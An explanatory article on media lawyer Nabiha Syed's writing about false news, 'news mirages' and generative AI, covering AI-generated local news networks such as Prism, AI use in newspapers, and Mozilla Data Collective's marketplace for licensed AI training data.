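# Nabiha Syed on generative AI, journalism and the information ecosystem

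## Syed's media-law career and her 2017 essay on false news

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer and executive. Since July 2024 she has led the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. She has written and spoken about how generative AI affects journalism. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. Its training data includes news articles, so news organisations both supply material for the technology and compete with it. Before turning to this subject, Syed spent years defending reporters in court and wrote a 2017 essay on false news, at a time when chatbots could not yet write a passable article.

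According to the résumé in DirectWomen's *Nabiha Syed* (2024), Syed began her legal career with a fellowship at The New York Times in 2011 and 2012, where she worked on freedom-of-information suits and checked investigations for libel before they ran. She then spent three years at the law firm Levine Sullivan Koch & Schulz, and represented The Guardian over the documents Edward Snowden leaked. At BuzzFeed, from 2015 to 2019, she directed the defence against more than four dozen lawsuits. The best known concerned the Steele dossier, a set of unverified memos about Donald Trump and Russia that BuzzFeed published in 2017. Several oligarchs sued over it, and BuzzFeed's defence succeeded. BuzzFeed also lent her to its data science team to build an internal ethics assessment for machine-learning products.

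She joined The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, as its general counsel. She became chief executive after its leaders fell out publicly before its launch, and ran it until 2024, the year the news organisation CalMatters acquired it. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced her appointment, she described her whole career as a struggle with how technology can "uplift or stifle human agency". She also sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, so she is responsible for a publisher's interests as well as a technology organisation's.

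### Libel and Section 230

Libel is a published false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the person suing usually has to prove fault as well as falsity. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public official has had to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The Court later extended this rule to public figures, while a private person generally has to show at least carelessness. The Court has called false statements of fact worthless in themselves, but it protects some of them to protect true speech, as *Managing the Misinformation Marketplace* (2019) explains. In 2012 it struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because several justices feared that the government would draw up a list of other lies to punish.

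A libel claim also requires injury to a particular person's reputation. Much false news, such as an invented story about vaccines, injures no particular person's reputation, so nobody can sue for libel over it. Yet the threat of a suit can silence accurate reporting. In the Shorenstein Center's *Transcript of the 2018 Salant Lecture on Freedom of the Press* (2018), Syed talks about freelancers who have no insurance and believe that the truth of a story will protect them, although proving it can cost more than they have.

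Someone who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the person who first published it, and a distributor such as a bookshop can become liable once it knows what it is selling. Armijo (2023) describes Section 230, a US law of 1996, as giving online platforms immunity from most of this liability. The immunity covers what users post, but not what a company writes itself. The oligarchs could therefore sue BuzzFeed over the dossier, but a suit against Facebook over users' links to it would almost certainly have failed. Syed explained in *Real Talk About Fake News* (2017) that the immunity was meant to encourage platforms to remove offensive material and to avoid "collateral censorship", in which a company deletes lawful posts for fear of being sued over them. A chatbot's answer does not fit neatly into either category, user posts or the company's own writing, and in a 2026 interview with MIT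 Solve Syed turned for a precedent to product liability, the law on injuries from defective products.

### Three theories of free speech

*Real Talk About Fake News* appeared in the Yale Law Journal's online Forum in October 2017, when Syed was an assistant general counsel at BuzzFeed. She thought the alarm over the 2016 presidential election was about why false information planted on purpose could suddenly spread so fast and persuade so well. Many people replied that false news had always existed, which Syed granted for stories about alien babies and Elvis sightings. She thought commentators should have been examining the system that spread hoaxes instead of individual hoaxes.

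She approaches that system through the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press from the US government but does not bind private companies. The legal scholar Kate Klonick had found that American lawyers trained in First Amendment law oversaw the moderation policies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and Syed concludes that the thinking behind the amendment shaped the platforms anyway. She describes three versions of that thinking and finds each inadequate.

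The most familiar metaphor for free speech is the "marketplace of ideas", which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought into American law in 1919. It holds that ideas compete, truth eventually wins, and the remedy for a falsehood is more speech. Syed objects that people online can easily avoid competing ideas, or never hear them among so many others. The metaphor also dates from a time when only a few people could address the general public, and it doesn't address powerful speakers who drown out weaker ones. Her example is the Saudi "cyber troops" who used more speech, in the form of unrelated content and hashtags, to bury posts critical of the regime.

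The autonomy theory is based on the speaker's right to choose a message. That right does not depend on whether anyone hears the message or learns anything true from it. Syed calls the theory convenient for platforms that wanted as many users as possible, because it is neutral about content. She doubts that false news would count as a problem under it.

In the collectivist theory, speech matters because citizens need information to govern themselves, so listeners have rights too. This was the reasoning behind American rules that required broadcasters to present public controversies fairly, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1969. Syed finds the approach "appealingly complete" because it covers both speakers and listeners, but too narrow because its focus on political deliberation leaves out the crude jokes and Prince cover songs that the internet is full of.

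The platforms borrowed from all three. Twitter called itself "the free speech wing of the free speech party", while Facebook banned posts that promoted suicide and YouTube banned pornography. Syed says these bans came from a concern that users would leave a place they disliked. Users could not tell what the platforms' principles were, and when false news became a crisis, the companies could not tell either.

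### Five features of online speech

Syed then turns from what speech ought to do to what happens to it online, and names five features that people can exploit.

The first is filters, needed because nobody can read everything. Users set some filters themselves, as when they choose search terms, and a search for "Obama birthplace" gives very different results from one for "Obama birth certificate fake". Other filters are algorithms that track what a person looks at and show more of it to hold their attention. Syed cites the BuzzFeed reporter Ryan Broderick, who clicked on Facebook's page for the Republican National Convention and soon got suggestions that included a neo-Nazi article, racist memes and a page for admirers of Vladimir Putin.

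The second is online communities. Someone who doubts that Obama was born in the United States can find many people online who agree, even if nobody nearby does. These groups produce information as well as consume it. Syed sees this as partly good, because traditional outlets were slow to cover stories such as the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. But members come to trust each other more than institutions, and a group can persuade itself that Obama's birth certificate is fake even after a television anchor has shown it.

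Syed illustrates the third feature, amplification, with the case of Seth Rich, a Democratic National Committee employee whose killing in Washington the police attributed to a botched robbery. WikiLeaks hinted that he might have leaked material to it, but few people noticed. Weeks later a local television station reported that a private investigator was looking into a connection, and users of 4chan, 8chan and Reddit started their own investigations. Up to this point the rumour was circulating at the fringe, which is Syed's first stage. In the second, people with large audiences treat the volume of talk as news. Prominent Twitter users spread the hashtag #SethRich to hundreds of thousands of followers. Fox News picked up the story, as did Breitbart and the Drudge Report, which feed hundreds of smaller sites.

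Repetition matters because people tend to judge familiar statements as true, an effect psychologists have documented since the 1970s. Someone might encounter the Rich story on talk radio, from a colleague, in a group text and on an evening news programme that debunks it, and even the debunking makes it more familiar. In her 2018 lecture Syed traced the same path for the rumour that George Soros was paying for a caravan of Central American migrants. It spread from message boards to well-connected Twitter users and blogs, then to Fox, then to mainstream outlets that mostly debunked it but still gave it attention.

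The fourth is speed, which matters partly because it lets people test material quickly. Syed describes a weekly event on the neo-Nazi blog The Daily Stormer at which users posted dozens of images for others to spread. The images that caught on survived, a test that would once have required slow and expensive focus groups. Automated accounts can then manipulate the filters by exaggerating interest in a story. Syed also cites an estimate that almost 60 per cent of readers share links without reading what is behind them.

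The fifth is profit. Advertising exchanges pay by the click, regardless of the article, so it makes business sense to produce as much content as possible with as little effort as possible. Teenagers in Macedonia did this with invented stories about the American election. They didn't need a printing press or delivery trucks, and the platforms displayed advertisements and news in almost the same form.

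Syed uses the list to interpret what the companies were already doing. Facebook's warnings on disputed articles addressed the filters, Twitter's search for bots addressed speed and amplification, and the decision by Google and Facebook to bar false-news sites from their advertising programmes addressed profit. She notes that the last measure would do nothing about propagandists who are not motivated by money.

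Syed concludes that it would be "precarious" to let private platforms decide alone what to censor, since public outcry is the only real check on them and outsiders can barely see what they do. She also rejects a hands-off policy, because it gives no guidance against organised manipulation. She wants a new theory that starts from the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin's idea of a "democratic culture", in which everyone should be able to take a meaningful part in producing and distributing culture, including politics. The theory should draw on psychology and sociology, and it would need far more information from the platforms than they were giving. Part of its purpose would be to hold accountable the automated systems that increasingly govern speech.

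### How well the essay holds up

Syed's essay builds a framework from other people's work and includes no measurements of her own. About a dozen of its citations are to BuzzFeed News, her employer's newsroom. Some of that reporting, including the Macedonian story, was the best available on the subject. But the essay does not show how much each feature contributes, or whether fixing one would leave fewer people believing false things. Both of its amplification stories are about rumours that spread widely, and Syed does not say how many die out on message boards.

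In her footnotes, Syed cites as contrary authority a 2017 study by Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, which compared news audiences across countries and found no support for the idea that they are more fragmented online than offline. She leaves her text on "echo chambers" as it is. The finding weakens the claim that the internet seals people off from other views. It does less to weaken the claim that small groups manufacture stories, because a few hundred committed people can push a rumour even if most of the public reads much the same news. By the 2018 lecture she was saying that fragmentation "isn't necessarily bad", provided that people use several sources and outlets keep some good faith towards facts. She was more troubled by operations that "masquerade as the press", for which she said there was no proper language yet. She and her colleague Sisi Wei later offered the term "news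 mirage".

Syed goes further than her source when she writes that people will rate a familiar false headline as more accurate than an unfamiliar true one. The manuscript behind this, by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, has a title that makes a weaker claim, *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*. Repetition can make a false headline more believable than it was before, but still less believable than a true one. The size of the whole problem is also in doubt. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces an argument by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that false news had less influence on the 2016 election than early reports suggested. Syed never claims that false news decided the election, but she does assume that it "persuades so effectively".

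The weakest step in Syed's reasoning is probably her dismissal of the collectivist theory. She says that none of the five features is visible under any of the three old theories. But by her own account, the collectivist theory covers the full system of speech and has been used against media oligopolies, so it should easily cover filters and profit incentives. She objects that it ignores non-political speech. That is a fair objection to a theory of the internet, but the false news in her essay is overwhelmingly political.

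The essay seems to have prompted more discussion than rebuttal. Techdirt (2018) had Syed on its podcast to discuss it, and Syed (2018), in *Real Talk About Fake News*, a talk at the research institute Data & Society, took questions alongside the misinformation researchers Claire Wardle and Joan Donovan. Legal scholars were working on the same problem at the same time. Napoli (2018), in *What If More Speech Is No Longer the Solution*, also questioned the assumptions behind the "more speech" remedy. Calvert and Vining (2018) kept the marketplace metaphor and proposed making real news more appealing, while *Helping Truth with Its Boots* (2017), which the Yale Law Journal published on the same day as Syed's essay, proposed that a private body accredit reliable journalism. Both proposals give a newsroom or a regulator a practical step to take, which Syed's framework does not.

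Her call for accountability has since met legal obstacles. *Amplification and Its Discontents* warns that some laws against amplification would be "flatly unconstitutional" in the United States. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about other people's posts as protected editorial judgment. It did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that only follow users' behaviour, the kind that worried Syed most. JOLT Digest reports that Illinois has overcome a First Amendment challenge from TikTok at an early stage of a lawsuit, after arguing that TikTok's recommendation system pursues engagement regardless of subject matter.

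The theory Syed asked for still has no settled form. One recent candidate is the "response principle" that John Wihbey discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Governing Babel*, a duty on platforms to take reasonable action when potential harms appear. Balkin (2023), whose idea was to be the theory's foundation, now thinks that changes in First Amendment doctrine will do little to repair the institutions that produce knowledge. He thinks it matters more to regulate the business models behind private speech governance and to rebuild those institutions. Syed had moved in the same direction by 2018. When asked about doctrine at Harvard, she said the issue was "so much bigger" and asked whether the press needed economic and cultural help.

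### When a machine writes the text

The essay does not discuss software that writes articles. Its closest example is make-your-own-hoax websites, which people used to claim that particular Indian restaurants in London sold human meat. Applying the five features to generative AI therefore extends Syed's argument rather than reporting her own view.

Syed's point about profit applies most directly to generative AI. She argued that advertising rewards producing the most content for the least effort, and generative AI cuts that effort to almost nothing. The Macedonian teenagers still had to find or make up their stories. Her point about speed also applies, though the gain now comes as much from faster writing as from faster sharing. Someone who wants to test fifty versions of a rumour can generate them all in a minute.

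Once a machine-written article is on the web, amplification works as before, except that the first stage is easier to fake because one person can produce what looks like a crowd. A chatbot's private answer differs because it may never circulate. But if the chatbot separately gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, they all become familiar with it without any message board or hashtag, and fact-checkers have no trending topic to notice.

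Filters still apply to chatbots but are harder to inspect. A search engine returns a list, so the reader can see the other results. A chatbot returns a single answer, shaped by its training data and by the wording of the question, much as the two searches about Obama gave different results. The idea of communities applies least to chatbots, because communities matter for articles that people share. Someone alone with a chatbot has no group vouching for the answer, so any trust they place in it comes from elsewhere.

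All five features describe how text reaches people after somebody has written it. In 2017, Syed could assume a human author, such as a teenager in Macedonia or a user of 4chan. A false sentence produced by generative AI may have no human author, but libel law, with its questions about what the publisher knew, was designed for human authors.

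## Her warning that generative AI would produce imitation news

Syed directly addressed machine-written text six years after the essay, when she was running The Markup. On 19 December 2023, she and Sisi Wei, the newsroom's editor-in-chief, sent subscribers a joint letter, *Have you heard about “news mirages”?* (2023). They thought news mirages would worsen the problem of news deserts, which are communities with little or no credible local news. A news mirage is material that a community takes for trustworthy news but that is not news. Their older examples were hot takes in local Facebook groups and unverified rumours on Reddit, so a mirage does not have to involve AI.

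Syed and Wei expected generative AI to make mirages much easier to create. Bad actors could produce enough text, audio, photos and video to obscure the little good information a community had. News organisations could also make mirages through what the pair called "unforced errors". Their example was Sports Illustrated. The technology site Futurism had reported that the magazine hired an outside company to supply promotional product reviews, and the company appeared to have invented the reviewers, complete with biographies and portraits. The reviews ran alongside real journalism and looked like it. Syed and Wei expected mirages to spread misleading information and further reduce people's trust in journalism.

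Wei published a companion piece, *News mirages (not news deserts) are the scarier problem*, as a prediction for Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, and credited Syed as a contributor. Wei defines a mirage more narrowly than the letter does. The affected community lacks reliable news and gets false information "and nothing else", and the people behind the mirage want to manipulate the community, above all in how it votes. Sports Illustrated does not fit this definition, because its readers had plenty of other news and the reviews were meant to sell products. The letter's definition covers the magazine, but it also covers everything from a neighbour's rumour to a propaganda campaign, which makes it hard to say how common mirages are.

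After she moved to the Mozilla Foundation, Syed used an even broader term. In an interview with The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*, she gave "the onslaught of AI slop" as one reason to ask again why people care about the open web. "Slop" commonly means low-quality AI output of any kind, most of which is not presented as news. The remark therefore shows that her concern had widened, but it adds little to her specific prediction of 2023.

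### Imitation local news in 2026

Imitation local news is older than ChatGPT. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed local sports and attractions with stories slanted in favour of Democratic candidates. On the right, the company Metric Media created an estimated 1,200 sites. Journalists call such sites "pink slime". Their owners already used simple algorithms or cheap labour to rewrite other outlets' stories, so Syed and Wei were really predicting that imitation news would become cheaper to produce.

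The cost of producing imitation news has fallen. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, refers to the rating company NewsGuard's count of 2,089 AI-generated news sites that did not disclose how they were made. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that researchers traced more than 200 slop sites to a single group because the operators had left their AI prompts visible in the sites' code.

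One network, Prism News, was an Israeli start-up with four employees and more than 200 American sites, some for hobbies such as sourdough baking and others for local news. Interlochen Public Radio investigated its site for Grand Traverse County in *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026). The site published two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 journalists who did not exist. The software rewrote stories from real outlets. Prism ran a piece about a young chicken farmer without contacting him, and illustrated it with a generated picture of a farm that was not his. Another article put Traverse City in the wrong part of Michigan, and a picture of a flood showed a raft rescue by sheriff's deputies that never happened.

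Prism denied copying anyone. Daniel Koren, who ran its partnerships, said that its system gathered facts from several sources and wrote an article from scratch, as the newsletter Spin Class reported in *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*. Reporters also follow up on each other's stories, but they can decide what to leave out. Interlochen Public Radio had withheld a teenager's name in a story about abuse at a residential facility, but Prism included the name in its version. Prism removed it after the station got in touch.

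The errors did more damage in Gallup, New Mexico, which had severe floods in July 2026. Prism's site for the county ran a story about a woman drowning, and residents believed that the floods had killed her. *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (Lohmann, 2026) cites a city official who said she had died the year before. Another story described two women being robbed and beaten at the local Walmart, but the robbery had happened in 2020. The police had to ask residents to rely on verified sources. Prism then published an article about officials' warnings against AI misinformation without mentioning that the warnings were about Prism, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way*.

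Prism presented itself as a remedy for news deserts and hoped to earn advertising revenue from automated production. It disclosed its use of AI on its site, though apparently not on its social media accounts. It does not closely match either route in the 2023 letter, because it was neither trying to swing an election nor a respected publication that had made a mistake. Syed's 2017 point about profit explains Prism better than the letter's reference to "bad actors" does.

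Its geography also differs from what Wei described. A program that rewrites local news depends on existing local reporting. In Traverse City, Prism could take stories from several working newsrooms, and the result was mostly accurate, if parasitic. In Gallup, where the daily paper had closed in February, it seems to have relied largely on Facebook posts, according to Alex Mahadevan, director of the Poynter Institute's media literacy project, who took this as a sign that Gallup must be a true news desert. Zachary Metzger, who runs Northwestern University's count of local news outlets, disagrees, because the area still has a weekly paper and two public radio stations. But he does think that thin coverage causes such software to include events from years ago without detecting that they are old.

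Another network, Nota News, had also said that it was filling news deserts. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that several of Nota's 11 sites were in counties that Northwestern did not list as deserts. Poynter found that Nota had lifted material more than 70 times, from at least 29 outlets. Many of the stories carried the byline of a real person, who admitted using the company's AI tools to rewrite local reporting and publishing it as his own.

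The political imitation news that worried Wei has also appeared. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races. They closely resemble the 2022 sites, so AI may have changed little except the labour needed to produce them.

### AI writing in established newspapers

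Unforced errors are harder to count, because newspapers seldom announce them. In 2024 a reporter in Wyoming exposed a rival at the Cody Enterprise who had been using AI to write stories. An article about a parade revealed the AI use, according to Fortune (2024), because it ended by explaining how journalists structure a news article.

A larger study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The team, led from the University of Maryland, ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000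 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest combined share of any topic. Pangram flagged 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8 per cent of English articles.

Detectors make mistakes, but probably too few to explain these figures. Pangram's makers report one false alarm per 100,000 news articles, and an outside test found about 80 per 100,000. The exact figures are less certain. The researchers ran a sample through a rival detector, which agreed with Pangram on 98 per cent of the articles labelled human but only 78 per cent of those labelled AI. Pangram also cannot show whether AI drafted half of a mixed article or tidied a few paragraphs.

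The researchers then checked 100 AI-labelled articles and 100 human-labelled ones by hand, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. These results are good evidence for the second half of Syed and Wei's warning, that real newsrooms would produce false material by accident. Some of the gap may come from weak editing at the small papers that use AI most, but their readers get the errors either way. Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven told readers about any use of AI.

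The 9 per cent figure does not measure how much American news is imitation, because a weather report that software wrote from an accurate forecast is still a weather report. The study's clearest example of imitation news is the Argonaut, an outlet that published only articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, credited to reporters of whom the researchers could find no trace.

### Readers, belief and trust

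Counts of imitation news sites don't measure how many people read them. Koren told Spin Class that the vast majority of Prism's sites got very little traffic and that many had "virtually no readers at all", partly because Google had not yet indexed them. He was answering complaints and had a reason to play the sites down, but a company that depends on advertising doesn't usually volunteer that nobody visits its sites. NewsGuard's count of 2,089 sites has the same limitation, as does the often repeated fact that pink slime sites have outnumbered real local news organisations since 2024.

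Sceptics about false news, like those who doubted its effect on the 2016 election, would say that people have limited attention, and that making articles easier to produce does not make anyone read them. On this view, generative AI mostly adds more articles when there were already too many for anyone to read.

The argument is weaker where there is little competition for attention. Prism's Gallup site had roughly 7,400 followers on Facebook. About 250 people shared its Walmart story, and most of the dozens of comments were complaints about security at the store, which people would be unlikely to have made if they had known the robbery was six years old. KOB's *New Mexico coach shares warning after AI spreads fake articles* describes a similar case on a smaller scale. Acquaintances of a youth basketball coach sent him false articles about himself and asked why he had been suspended. Both cases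 are evidence that some people believed a particular story, but they don't show how often this happens, because journalists hear about the stories that cause trouble and not the ones everybody ignored.

AI-made falsehoods have reached larger audiences outside news sites. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and drew a combined tens of millions of views. Most of the items either impersonated somebody or were wholly fabricated. But a view may last only a second as someone scrolls, and the total does not measure how many viewers were deceived.

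Direct traffic may also understate the reach of a fake news site. According to Huo, ChatGPT's answers picked up the sites promoting Democratic candidates, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Someone could therefore absorb a claim from an imitation newspaper without visiting it.

The evidence on trust is indirect. In a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of Americans said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. Experiments they review found that people rate a story as less credible when it is labelled as machine-written, and that inexperienced readers seldom recognise AI text without a cue. Syed and Wei's two harms therefore tend to fall on different people, since a false story misleads readers who don't realise what it is but can damage trust only among those who find out. A newsroom that labels its AI copy may also lose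 more trust than one that hides it. None of this measures whether residents of Gallup or Traverse City now think less of their real local papers, as the letter predicted.

### The case for automated local news

Some journalists think the technology could help the communities Syed and Wei were worried about. Pete Pachal, who trains newsrooms to use AI, argues this in *The impact of AI on local journalism*. A reporter may need several hours to cover a long school board meeting, and software can cut that to minutes. Many towns no longer have a reporter, so the realistic alternative to an AI summary is no coverage. Pachal sees nothing wrong with AI copy if it informs people, a human has checked it and the newspaper is open about it. He blames concealment for most of the scandals, including the one at Sports Illustrated.

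A company called Daily News is now trying something close to this. Its software writes articles from public meeting transcripts and government documents, and a local editor pays at least $299 a month to run a paper with it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, published in December 2026, counts 45 papers so far. Thirty-four have a human editor, and the other eleven carry a notice that they have none. Unlike Prism, Daily News starts from public records rather than a rival's reporting, and it credits articles to a "business desk" or "profiles desk" rather than to invented people. Its editors can still leave almost everything to the software. One editor spends a total of four to six hours a day running papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland.

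Whether such a paper is a mirage depends on whether its articles are true and whether anyone checks them, and readers can't easily tell either from the page. Established publishers are also turning to AI. Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that in November 2026 executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old newspaper company, told staff that its traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business. Syed and Wei could treat Sports Illustrated as a lapse by a publication that knew better, but it is harder to see automation as a lapse when a publisher plans it.

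### The "last mile"

As a remedy, Syed and Wei proposed the journalistic "last mile", in which journalists not only publish reliable information but also make sure that people receive it and can act on it. As Wei's piece explains more fully, journalists who only debunk false stories turn a mirage back into a desert, so they must also supply real reporting. They should then deliver it, teach people to recognise manipulation, and support residents already working on their own solutions.

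The letter lists what The Markup had done along these lines. It had built a tool to detect when Twitter was throttling, or deliberately slowing, links to certain websites, and had added features to Blacklight, which lets anyone inspect how a website treats their privacy. It had helped students, teachers, local journalists and nonprofits investigate unequal internet service in their areas without writing code. It had also run workshops in communities it had reported on.

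Syed and Wei were partly advertising their own newsroom, and they gave no figures for how many people used the tools or what those people did as a result. The remedies also only loosely fit the problem. Blacklight can show a resident of Gallup which companies are tracking them on a news site, but not that the drowning in the headline happened a year earlier. The workshops come closer to addressing the problem, but they reach one roomful of people at a time, while Mahadevan thought he could build a network the size of Prism's in "maybe a day".

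A simpler response helped in Gallup. The police posted their warning on Facebook, where the false stories were spreading, and the weekly Gallup Sun published its own. This was last-mile work in Syed and Wei's sense, because the police and the paper went to where readers were and told them what to do. Nobody has reported how many of the people who shared the Walmart story saw either warning.

Ordinary investigative reporting has a clearer record against the sites themselves. Nota took down its network within days of questions from Axios. Futurism's *Sloperation Down* describes how the South Florida Standard, another site with invented journalists, closed after reporters exposed it. *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news sites* (Howard, 2026) reports that Prism shut all of its sites about a month after Interlochen Public Radio's investigation, though the company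 said only that it had finished an "initial experiment".

Those closures left the towns in the position Wei said debunking alone would leave them in. Gallup still has no daily paper. One of the area's two public radio stations got 95 per cent of its revenue from federal funding, which Congress cut in 2025. Delivering news to these towns only helps if somebody has paid for the reporting, and Metzger says that charitable money for local news goes mostly to cities and fairly affluent places. He doubts that AI journalism will make up the difference in rural ones.

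## Consent and payment for the work that trains AI models

AI companies could help pay for the reporting their models learn from. Syed touched on this in June 2023, in a newsletter for The Markup about her three-year-old son, who had started asking for bedtime stories from ChatGPT. One favourite retold the 2021 Suez Canal crisis in the style of *The Little Engine That Could*. ChatGPT can imitate a children's book because of its training data, and Syed wrote that companies had gathered and used much of that data "without explicit consent". She mentioned artists who feared that AI would replace them and the Hollywood writers' strike then under way, and she wanted the world to continue to "value and reward human creativity". She did not say who should pay whom, and she also worried about unequal access to AI in schools and the water ChatGPT consumes.

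By September 2026 she was more specific. She told MIT Solve that for a couple of years the Mozilla Foundation had been hearing from creators who felt that companies were scraping their data (collecting it automatically from websites) and stealing it. Their case, in her words, was "We deserve to be paid", and they also felt they deserved to refuse and to control how others used their work. Developers had told the foundation that they did not want stolen information and would like an easy way to do the right thing. Syed said the foundation had built a company to meet these demands.

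The creators were making separate claims to consent, payment and control. Consent means a company asks before it copies something. Payment means the owner gets money, whether or not anybody asked first. Control means the owner can limit later uses, for example by allowing research but not commercial products. Control is the hardest to provide because a developer can't easily remove one article from a trained model, and an outsider can't easily check whether it is there.

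Journalists often don't own the work they create. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so it can consent to its use in AI training and collect the payment without asking the reporters.

### How Mozilla Data Collective works

The company Syed was describing is Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace for datasets. In the launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), she called for systems that "support and protect data agency" and criticised the few technology companies that want to monopolise the industry. Her statement was about control and did not mention payment, though the rest of the announcement did.

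Whoever uploads a dataset chooses the terms. They can give it away, require credit, allow only research, exclude certain regions or charge a fee. They can also insist on approving each download request. If an archive charges $1,000, the buyer pays $1,050 and the platform keeps the extra $50. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) described the same arrangement at the launch, but paid datasets became available only on 30 July 2026. According to Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company that signed up as an early seller, only verified organisations can charge. A freelance reporter would therefore need to find or form an organisation to sell their articles.

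By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). The marketplace had become a separate British company by then. The foundation had committed up to $10 million to it and had paid in half.

Syed said that buyers get assurances that the data is "actually fairly obtained". SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that the company reviews every organisation and dataset, and rejects copyrighted material if the uploader does not hold the rights. The company is stricter than American law because it does not accept fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, as a justification.

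Mozilla Data Collective's legal promises are weaker. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), which predate paid datasets, the uploader guarantees that it has all the necessary rights and consents, while Mozilla does not guarantee that the data is free of infringement. The uploader must also enforce its own licence, so a small language community that found its recordings in a commercial product would have to pursue the buyer itself. Mozilla can cut off a user who breaks the rules but has no obligation to watch for violations. The terms also make Mozilla's hosting licence exclusive unless the uploader opts out, which is an odd default for a service that promises control.

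E.M. Lewis-Jong, the company's founder, tells Cullen (2026) in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* that contracts, automated checks, take-down procedures and user reports of misuse do not eliminate the chance of bad actors.

The platform does carry journalism. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL, 2026) has posted 350,485 articles from its Persian service, published between 2001 and March 2026. It forbids anyone to sell them or train AI on them, even though the platform is a marketplace for AI data. RFE/RL has also posted more than 105,000 articles from its Tatar-Bashkir service. By contrast, the Swiss publisher Somedia waived all its copyright in articles from the Romansh daily La Quotidiana, according to Pro Svizra Rumantscha's *Sursilvan Newspaper Corpus* (2025), so anyone can use them for any purpose.

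RFE/RL took no money but kept control, while Somedia gave its consent without keeping control or taking money. Both chose their own terms, as the platform is supposed to allow. Neither example shows that anyone will pay for news on the platform, and Pangeanic does not describe any of the early sellers it names as a news publisher.

### Trust as a "moat"

Syed also makes a business argument for this kind of restraint. She concedes that a company loses revenue in the short term when it turns down paid work because it would not serve its community. But she thinks technology is getting easier to build, so a technical lead protects a company less than it used to. She bets that companies will last if their communities keep coming back because they trust them. Trust would then be the "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. As an example, she said that trust had grown from a dataset of Mandarin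 speakers who stutter, which was made after people asked for more data on accessibility.

Mozilla Data Collective has borne the short-term cost. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that it had rejected work that would have broken its rules on paying data workers. It can't yet show the long-term benefit, because the foundation's money covers the shortfall. At a fee of 5 per cent, the platform would need to handle $200 million in sales to collect as much as the foundation has committed. The makers of the best-known chatbots are also a counterexample, because they scraped first and negotiated later without losing their users.

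The argument is stronger for suppliers of data than for users of chatbots. Lewis-Jong points out that the company's three-minute launch video came from three hours of filming, and that most of what people record never reaches the web. A developer who wants that unpublished material has to persuade somebody to hand it over. Newspapers have less leverage because they have already put their best material online, where AI companies can copy it whether or not the publishers trust them.

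### What publishers have been paid

Syed does not appear to have commented publicly on any particular publisher's licensing deal or copyright suit. Her seat on the Scott Trust's board ties her to The Guardian, whose parent company announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in February 2025, but the seat is not evidence of what she thinks about that deal.

Everything PR News, a trade site, counts more than 40 deals between AI companies and publishers or platforms as of November 2026. Google has a paid pilot with more than 400 publications. AI companies face 80 active copyright suits in the United States in 2026, according to UBC Wiki. Many publishers are both suing and licensing. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft when it agreed to license its journalism to Amazon, as Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported. Suing one company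 while selling to another is consistent with wanting payment, but it is weaker evidence of whether the publisher would ever refuse a good offer.

The largest deal on record is between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. Everything PR News' *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) puts it at up to $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. The number of articles it covers is not public. If it were ten million, about as many works as the news publishers are asserting in their case against OpenAI, the payment would be up to $5 per article per year. A reporter with 2,000 articles in the archive would account for up to $10,000 a year, but it is not clear from the reported figure how much of that, if any, goes to reporters.

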